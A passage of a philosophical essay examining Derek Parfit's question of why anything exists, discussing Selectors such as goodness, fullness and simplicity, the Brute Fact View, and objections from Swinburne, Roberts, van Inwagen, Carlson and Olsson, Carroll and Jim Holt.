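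Fullness does better as a candidate for the Selector. On what Parfit calls the Maximalist View, fullness is the Selector, so being possible and part of the fullest way for reality to be is enough for being actual. This view is bleak in one respect, because the fullest reality includes every possible world of unrelieved misery, whereas the 1991 variant includes only good worlds. The Maximalist View's main difficulty is that it gives us no reason to expect simple laws. Elegance would explain such laws, and Parfit says some physicists are inclined to believe the laws are as beautiful as they could be. But laws determine how things behave and may not determine how many things there are, so elegance might need another Selector as well.

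A recent argument favours goodness and fullness over an ordinary physical universe. Bentham's Bulldog describes it in *We Finally Published the Paper on the Anthropic Argument For God's Existence*, about a paper written with Amos Wollen. The argument uses the self-indication assumption, which treats your existence as evidence that there are more people. If a coin toss creates one person on heads and ten on tails, and you know it created you, you should think tails ten times as likely as heads. By the same reasoning, you should believe in the largest possible number of people, which no standard physical theory predicts. The main options left are God, axiarchism and the existence of every possible world. The blogger thinks the last of these undermines our trust in the laws of nature, since many worlds would match ours until now and then fall into chaos. The argument depends on extending a disputed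 assumption from ten people to infinities of different sizes, and people who accept it in the coin case need not go that far.

### More likely, or actual

Talk of coincidence seems to assume that all the cosmic possibilities were equally likely, which Parfit denies. He calls a universe of spherical iron stars more likely than one whose stars are shaped like Queen Victoria, meaning roughly that it had a greater chance of being how reality is. He doesn't mean that we have evidence for it, since we know that neither universe is actual.

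One might object that our sense of what is likely comes from living in a world where gravity makes large bodies round. Parfit could reply that simplicity makes the difference, because specifying the shape of Queen Victoria takes far more detail than specifying a sphere.

If possibilities can differ in this way, the special ones may have been more likely than the rest. Parfit counts this as another way of saying that their special features are Selectors, so it does not remove the need for a Selector. These features would be only Probabilistic Selectors, though, and he is mainly interested in Effective ones. It is no great coincidence when a heavily loaded die lands on six, but the loading did not guarantee the result. Similarly, the no-coincidence argument does not establish that some feature settled what reality would be like, since the feature may only have made that reality more likely.

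### Swinburne's objection

In his reply to the shorter version of the essay, published in Polish as *Odpowiedź Derekowi Parfitowi* (2004), Richard Swinburne rejects explanations of this kind. He agrees that nothing could cause everything, but he holds that only substances, meaning individual things such as a stone, a person or God, bring things about. When a stone falls, the law of gravity describes how the Earth attracts it, and he thinks we can reduce talk of laws to talk of the powers of things. Food appears on the tables of the hungry because somebody thought it would be good to put it there, not because its being there is good. Swinburne also argues that if goodness or simplicity had produced the Universe, we should expect them to produce smaller things within it too, and we never see that happen.

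Mawson replies that values do make a direct difference to the world. The person who brings the food knows that feeding the hungry is good, and Mawson thinks the best explanation is that it *is* good and the person recognises this. But this assumes that moral truths explain our moral beliefs, and there are other explanations. Leslie himself told Lougheed that his own ethical beliefs come mainly from social pressure. Mawson also grants that, at most, we see values change the beliefs of people who already exist.

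Parfit can give a simpler answer, at least for fullness. A Selector applies to how the whole of reality is, so it need not have visible effects on the parts. If all possible worlds exist, food appears on the table in some and not in others, and we have no reason to expect it in ours. Goodness is more vulnerable to the objection, because a reality with fewer hungry people would seem better as a whole.

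Parfit and Swinburne's underlying disagreement is about whether a law can hold without any things for it to govern. Parfit thinks of a Selector as the kind of law that physicists look for, except that it is not part of the Universe. If Swinburne is right that laws only describe what things have the power to do, no law could explain why there are any things.

Swinburne prefers to stop at a single God with unlimited power, knowledge and freedom, whom he considers the simplest possible substance. Parfit replies in his second instalment that if it is random which cosmic possibility is actual, we should not expect it to be as simple and unarbitrary as God's existence is supposed to be, so God's existing for no reason would be a remarkable piece of luck. Swinburne can say that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, but he also insists that simplicity is a test for weighing evidence and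 does not produce anything. If, before we consider any evidence, a simple God was more likely to exist than a complicated one, simplicity is what Parfit calls a Probabilistic Selector. Swinburne could answer that he is talking only about what it is rational to believe, but it would then be unclear why it is rational to favour simpler hypotheses if simpler possibilities are no more likely to be actual.

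### Whether goodness is a special case

Roberts accepts that goodness could explain why the world exists but thinks Parfit was wrong to extend this kind of explanation to other Selectors. To call a possibility the best is to say that it ought to exist, and no other Selector has this built-in link to existence. Three cats and four cats necessarily make seven cats, but this has no bearing on whether there should be any cats. Similarly, to call a reality the fullest is only to describe how much it would contain. On this view, Parfit's generalisation leaves out the part of axiarchism that explains why the world exists.

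Goodness differs from fullness in this way, but the difference helps less than Roberts thinks. That something ought to exist does not imply that it does, and Roberts grants that the further claim that the ethical demand has creative power is extraordinary. Steinhart could find no explicit argument for axiarchism in the literature and built one for Leslie's version. In Steinhart's argument, the best possible principle would be that whatever ought to be so is so, and any true principle is better than any false one. If the best principle were false, some true principle would therefore be better than it, which is impossible. But the argument uses "better" in two senses. A false report of peace describes something better than a true report of war does, even though the true report is better as a report.

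Parfit's own argument doesn't need a built-in link. If we discovered that every possible world exists, we would find it hard to believe that this was chance, whether or not fullness involves any kind of "ought". Roberts gives axiarchists a reason to think that goodness is a more natural Selector than the others, but he does not show that the others couldn't explain anything.

### Whether value could have failed to rule

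Leslie makes a stronger claim, that value necessarily rules reality. He explains it to Lougheed with the example of enjoying a piece by Mozart. If the enjoyment is good in itself on Monday, exactly the same enjoyment must be good on Friday, since intrinsic goodness cannot come and go while everything else stays the same. Similarly, Leslie thinks that if an ethical need ever has creative power, it has that power necessarily. He admits that this does not prove the power is real. In *The Miracle of Theism*, J. L. Mackie found no contradiction in Leslie's theory but thought we should treat such power as impossible, because he did not believe in objective values.

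Parfit believes that some truths are necessary even though one can deny them without contradicting oneself. He agrees, for example, that undeserved suffering could not have failed to be bad. But he thinks we can clearly conceive of value's failing to rule, "if only because it seems so clear that value does not rule". Leslie's comparison with Mozart does little to help Leslie here, because if value's creative power is either always present or always absent, evidence that value does not rule our world is also evidence that it could not rule any other.

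If value could not have failed to rule, the best reality may be the only possible one. Roberts recognises this danger and leaves it unresolved. Axiarchists would then lose Parfit's no-coincidence argument, which assumes that reality might have been some other way.

Roberts defends Leslie's claim by asking where ethical requirements get their authority. He borrows an argument from the seventeenth-century philosopher Ralph Cudworth, who held that a ruler cannot create an obligation to obey him by commanding people to obey. The command is pointless if they are already obliged and has no force if they are not. Authority must therefore start with something that doesn't depend on a further command, which for Cudworth is justice. Roberts concludes that recognising an ethical truth already involves recognising that it rules. On this view, since Parfit accepts both ethical truths and Selectors, he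 should have to explain how value could fail to rule.

Value could be said to "rule" either by having authority over what people ought to do or by settling what exists, as a Selector would have to. The requirement not to be cruel has the same authority whether or not people violate it. Roberts quotes Joseph Butler's sermon on the natural supremacy of conscience, but in the same sermon Butler says that conscience would govern the world if it had power to match its authority. Roberts thinks that explaining how value could fail to rule, as Parfit must, is about as hard as explaining evil, as the axiarchists must. Butler's distinction between authority and power makes Parfit's task much easier than theirs.

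## Where explanation stops, and whether nothingness was to be expected

If some Selector rules reality, we can still ask why that one rules and not another. The American writer Jim Holt put this question to Parfit in Oxford while researching *Why Does the World Exist?* (2012), a book of conversations with philosophers and scientists. According to VQR's review of the book, *Much Ado About Nothing*, Parfit shrugged and said that unless we settle on a particular Selector, we will face Selectors without end. Parfit gives a fuller answer in his essay.

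### Higher Selectors

A Selector determines which cosmic possibility is actual. A higher Selector would determine which explanatory possibility holds, for example whether the Selector is goodness or fullness, or whether there is no Selector. In the second instalment in the London Review of Books, Parfit points out that the Brute Fact View might itself have an explanation. It seems to be the simplest explanatory possibility, since it is only the claim that reality has no explanation. If it were true *because* it was the simplest, simplicity would be a higher Selector, even though nothing had selected between the ways that reality might be. But the true explanatory possibility might be the least arbitrary one, or the one that explains most, and the Brute Fact View is neither.

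Many people who accept the Brute Fact View think it must be true, because they assume that any explanation would have to be causal. If they see that other explanations make sense, they may say instead that reality merely happens to have no explanation. Parfit grants that this might be so, but argues that if it is a matter of chance whether reality is random, we cannot assume that it is.

Each answer seems to raise a further question, so Parfit looks for a necessary truth that would end the series. Logic doesn't supply one, since we can say without contradiction either that there is a Selector or that there isn't. Causal necessity doesn't either, because it holds only within reality. Some theists call God's existence metaphysically necessary, meaning that God depends on nothing and that nothing could end his existence. But such a being might still never have existed. Parfit also disagrees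 with Leslie and Roberts, who think goodness needs no higher Selector because it had to be the Selector.

An endless series of explanations would not help. Reality might be as good as it could be because it is best that goodness should rule, and this might be true because its being true is best, and so on. Every claim in the series would have a reason, just as every bounce of Parfit's eternal ball has a cause. But we could still ask why this whole series holds, rather than another series or none.

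Parfit also argues that a Selector cannot settle whether it rules, since it cannot settle anything unless it does rule. So even if it would be best for goodness to be the highest Selector, that could not make it so. Similarly, two rival constitutions may each contain a clause making it the supreme law, but these clauses do not settle which constitution is in force.

Parfit concludes that the highest Selector, if there is one, must merely happen to rule. It does not rule by necessity, it cannot have made itself rule, and there is nothing above it that could have made it rule.

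### Where the brute fact comes

Parfit distinguishes this from the Brute Fact View, which it may resemble, by saying that "it makes a difference where the brute fact comes". He thinks something may explain what reality is like even if nothing explains why that explanation holds. He adds that most scientific explanations also rest on something unexplained.

Parfit thinks the difference matters mainly because there are countless cosmic possibilities but few plausible explanatory ones. Suppose there are ten possible highest laws, all equally likely. One is that fullness rules, another is that there is no Selector, and the other eight would each produce something less than the fullest reality. Suppose also that there are a trillion cosmic possibilities, which are equally likely if there is no Selector. If we then learn that every possible world exists, the Brute Fact View implies that this had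 a one in a trillion chance. On the Maximalist View, the only luck was that fullness was the highest law, which had a one in ten chance. Since the two views started out equally likely, the Maximalist View is now a trillion times more likely than the Brute Fact View.

The weak point in Parfit's argument is its count of only ten possible highest laws. Every cosmic possibility has some peculiarity, as the possibility of 58 worlds does, so we could list a trillion possible highest laws, one for each peculiarity. If these were all equally likely, it would be as great a coincidence for fullness to be the highest law as for the fullest reality to exist for no reason, and we would gain nothing by moving the brute fact up a level. Parfit avoids this by counting only *plausible* explanatory possibilities, and he says that he takes some to be more probable than others. That is reasonable, but it makes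 the highest Selector one of a few favoured possibilities from the start. Someone who accepts this could equally say that the fullest reality was one of a few favoured cosmic possibilities. Parfit would answer that fullness is then a Probabilistic Selector. This keeps his claim that special features matter, but it makes the contrast between the two levels less sharp than he suggests.

Parfit also replies to those who think that an explanation resting on a brute fact is merely a better description. He says we may need to look for explanations even to find out what reality is like. If our world seems to have a feature that is unlikely to be a coincidence, we may suspect that this feature is a Selector. That suspicion might lead us to confirm that our world has the feature, and to conclude either that ours is the only world or that there are others like it. We could then learn about parts of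 reality that we will never observe.

### A selection without a process

Parfit thinks random selection among cosmic possibilities poses no real problem, though it can seem baffling. We may wonder what process could have picked whether time had a beginning, or whether anything would ever exist, and when it could have done so. Parfit replies that exactly one cosmic possibility must be actual, so logic ensures that there is a selection without any process to make it. If it is also necessary that one of the explanatory possibilities merely happens to hold, he thinks this is no more mysterious than the random movement of a particle.

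This removes the hidden machinery, but logic guarantees only that *some* possibility is actual, whereas a Selector has to explain which one is. Carlson and Olsson want to remove the remaining mystery by treating a Selector as just a property that raises the probability of any reality that has it, with an Effective Selector raising it to 1. This makes the idea more modest but loses part of what Parfit meant, because an outcome can have probability 1 without anything making it happen. For example, a dart thrown at random at a board with infinitely many points has probability 1 of missing any given point.

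### Carroll's doubt

The physicist Sean Carroll (2018), in *Why Is There Something, Rather Than Nothing?*, doubts that reality as a whole has any reason. We can say why a glass fell because its fall belongs to a wider setting, but reality has no wider setting. Carroll also thinks that it is useful to talk about causes for things like glasses but not in fundamental physics, where the laws describe patterns that relate conditions at different times. A world that follows such patterns is orderly enough to study, whether or not the patterns have a reason.

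Parfit could accept much of this, since he agrees that reality has no cause and claims only that it *might* have some other explanation. Carroll considers whether our universe satisfies a special principle, such as simplicity or beauty, and objects that we would then have to ask why that principle holds. But he allows that a deeper principle may explain why this universe exists, and that "the only brute fact is the validity of that principle". This is very close to Parfit's view of the highest Selector.

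Parfit and Carroll differ more over whether a law can explain what exists. If a law only summarises a pattern in what exists, then "whatever is possible is actual" would describe a reality containing every possibility without explaining it. Carroll also finds it hard to see which principle could fit the universe we observe, with its apparently arbitrary particle masses and more than a trillion galaxies, far more than life needs.

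Kepler's explanation of the number of planets should worry Parfit. Kepler asked why there were exactly six, and proposed a model in which the five Platonic solids fit between their orbits. There are only five such solids, and five solids separate exactly six orbits, so it must have seemed easier to believe that geometry explained the number than that the match was chance. But it was chance, and there were more planets. Parfit's test for a credible Selector survives this example because it concerns only what it is reasonable to believe on the evidence we have. Still, Kepler's mistake shows how easily someone looking for a special feature can find one.

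### Simplicity at two levels

Parfit ends his essay by asking whether we should be astonished that anything exists. He says that people who are astonished assume reality should be as simple and unarbitrary as it could be, which he finds very plausible. But the simplest cosmic possibility is that nothing exists, and the simplest explanatory possibility is that there is no Selector. If nothing existed because that was the simplest possibility, there would be a Selector, so the explanation would not be as simple as it could be. If there were no Selector, reality would be random, and an empty reality would be only one of countless ways it might have turned out. Parfit concludes that we should not expect simplicity at both levels, and that if there is no Selector, we should not expect there to be nothing.

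Carlson and Olsson reply that Parfit has overlooked Probabilistic Selectors, since simplicity might make an empty reality likely without guaranteeing it. If simplicity gave an empty reality a 50% chance, for example, there could be neither an Effective Selector nor a universe, and this would be no more of a coincidence than a coin landing heads. The objection succeeds against the argument as Parfit states it. He could say he meant to exclude Selectors of both kinds, but he thinks there are some Probabilistic ones.

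They add that an empty reality is so much simpler than ours that learning there is no Selector might do little to reduce our surprise. This is harder to judge, since we have no common scale for the simplicity of galaxies and of explanations. They also argue that anyone who expects there to be no Selector because that is simplest has made simplicity a higher Selector, which adds complexity again. Parfit could reply without appealing to simplicity. If there are only a few plausible explanatory possibilities, it would not be very surprising if the one without any Selector merely happened to hold.

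### Whether emptiness had a chance

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued in 1996 that we should not have expected nothingness at all. Carlson and Olsson give his argument in a simplified form:

1. There are infinitely many cosmic possibilities.
2. At most one of them is empty.
3. All of them are equally likely to be actual.
4. So the probability that nothing exists is zero.

If the empty possibility had a probability of one in a million, a million and one equally likely possibilities would have probabilities that add up to more than 1. Any other positive probability leads to the same problem. A probability of zero does not make emptiness impossible, because every other possibility, including the actual one, also has a probability of zero. The argument therefore offers a reason why something exists, but not why this world does.

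Someone might question the second premise. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on nothingness raises the possibility that empty worlds differ in their laws, for example in how strong gravity would have been, in which case there would be infinitely many of them. This depends on whether laws can hold when there is nothing for them to govern, the question on which Parfit and Swinburne disagree.

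Van Inwagen defends the third premise by treating reality as an isolated system, since nothing outside it could influence it. He thinks we should regard all complete states of such a system as equally probable. He illustrates this with a Chinese political rally where thousands of people hold up red or white cards to form a portrait of Chairman Mao. If saboteurs have scrambled the seat numbers, we should expect a pink blur. Pure white is the simplest pattern, but it is no more likely than any other. With a thousand cards, each as likely to be red as white, every pattern has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the same point with a fair lottery, in which ticket 1,111,111 is easier to remember than ticket 4,169,681 but no more likely to win.

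Carlson and Olsson answer with universes that contain only a fair coin and a machine that tosses it until it lands tails, then stops for ever. There is one such universe for each of the sequences T, HT, HHT and so on. Given that one of these universes exists, the first has a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. If all universes were equally likely, the coin would be just as likely to land tails for the first time on the million-billionth toss as on the first, which is clearly false.

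This is a good reply. If the machine always made exactly ten tosses, all 1,024 sequences would be equally likely, as van Inwagen's premise requires. But the sequences in the example have different lengths, and the longer ones need more things to go a particular way. Their probabilities add up to 1, so infinitely many possibilities need not each have a probability of zero. Van Inwagen would have to explain why realities of very different sizes should be more like the patterns of cards than like these sequences.

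He might say that an empty reality also needs a great many things to go a particular way, since every possible object has to be absent. Carlson and Olsson reply that this makes emptiness very improbable only if we assume that each object's existence is not much less likely than its non-existence, and that different objects exist or fail to exist largely independently. They say the second assumption can hardly be right, since the probability that there are ostrich eggs depends on whether there are ostriches.

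But this example concerns objects within one world. Separate local worlds don't affect each other, so treating them as independent is more natural. If each of ten possible worlds had an even chance of existing, independently of the others, the probability that none existed would be 1 in 1,024. With infinitely many such worlds, it would be zero. One can avoid this result by denying that each world had an even chance. If the chances of successive worlds were 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the probability that none existed would be about 58%, even with infinitely many possible worlds. One can also deny that the worlds are independent, because a Selector such as simplicity could count against all of them at once. So van Inwagen has not shown that emptiness had no chance, and his critics have not shown that it was likely.

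### What Carlson and Olsson leave open

Carlson and Olsson argue that an empty reality is less arbitrary than a full one, because zero is the only non-arbitrary number of copies of each world. But they do not conclude that we ought to be surprised that something exists. They think the simplicity of a hypothesis ultimately matters, rather than the simplicity of an object. To compare the hypothesis that nothing exists with its rivals, we have to set aside our belief that anything exists and ask which hypothesis would fit most simply with our remaining beliefs. The hypothesis that nothing exists seems to fit them most simply.

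One open question is whether simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true or only easier to work with. If they are only easier to work with, we have no reason to be surprised when a simple one turns out to be false. The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum raised a similar doubt in conversation with Holt. VQR reports that he asked what makes simplicity "an ontological imperative" and traced the idea that nothingness is the normal state of affairs to the Christian doctrine that God created the world from nothing.

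The second question is whether we can suppose that we don't know we exist. If we can't, we cannot set aside the belief that something exists, and so cannot make the comparison. This worry seems less serious, because you can judge that your parents were unlikely to meet, and so that you were unlikely to be born, without imagining yourself in doubt about whether you exist. The first question matters more, because the case for expecting nothingness depends on a link between simplicity and truth.

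### Holt's Proof

After his visit to Parfit, Holt used the idea of higher Selectors to construct what he calls "The Proof", an answer to both of Parfit's questions. Michael Wood, reviewing Holt's book for the London Review of Books, enjoyed the proof's "swerves and leaps" but said he couldn't summarise it. Wood reports that when Holt sent the proof to Parfit, Parfit replied that it was very interesting and he would have to think about it carefully.

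Holt told Shelf Awareness, in *Jim Holt* (2012), that his answer rests on two principles, simplicity and fullness, which are the two candidates for the higher Selector in the Proof. If simplicity is the higher Selector, the simplest explanatory possibility holds, so there is no Selector and reality is random. Since very few cosmic possibilities are special, reality will almost certainly be an unremarkable one. If fullness is the higher Selector, all the Selectors operate together, but they conflict. Reality cannot be both completely full and completely empty, or both the best and the most orderly, since an occasional miracle might make it better but less orderly. No Selector can operate fully, so the result is again a mixture. Either way, we should expect what Holt, in a 2014 TED talk, called an "infinite, mediocre, incomplete mess".

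The talk contains a simpler argument that doesn't use the levels. Reality has to turn out some way. The emptiest, fullest or most elegant reality would need an explanation, but a generic reality needs none. This is close to what Parfit says about the Brute Fact View, except that Holt thinks reality is in fact generic.

In Backreaction's *Book review* (2012), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder objected that nearly every important term in the Proof is undefined. She asked how Holt can explain "ethically best" without drawing on the universe whose existence he wants to explain. This objection matters most for the half about fullness, which relies partly on the conflict between goodness and order. The half about simplicity requires only the claim that special realities are rare.

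It is also unclear why simplicity and fullness should be the only candidates for a higher Selector. Parfit mentions non-arbitrariness as another, and he thinks there may be no higher Selector at all. A conflict between Selectors also need not produce a messy world. Leibniz thought that the best possible world combined the simplest laws with the greatest variety of things. Such a world would be a compromise between simplicity and fullness, but still a very special reality.

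In an interview, Gilded Birds' *Jim Holt* (2013), Holt called the Proof "slightly tongue in cheek" but supported his conclusion by pointing to the sixty or so kinds of elementary particle, which he considers far more than necessary, and to the amount of suffering in the world. In the TED talk he added that radio telescopes in Antarctica had just confirmed inflation, which he took to predict a vast and mostly pointless universe. Later analysis showed that dust in our galaxy could account for the signal the telescopes detected, although the case for inflation never depended on that signal alone.

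The particles may even be evidence against Holt's view, much as simple laws are evidence against the Brute Fact View. Sixty kinds of particle is a lot compared with the most elegant universe we can imagine, but there is no upper limit to how many kinds a universe might contain, so a universe picked at random should be far messier than ours. Holt could reply that we live in an orderly part of a messy reality, but then he would have to explain why our part is more orderly than life seems to need.
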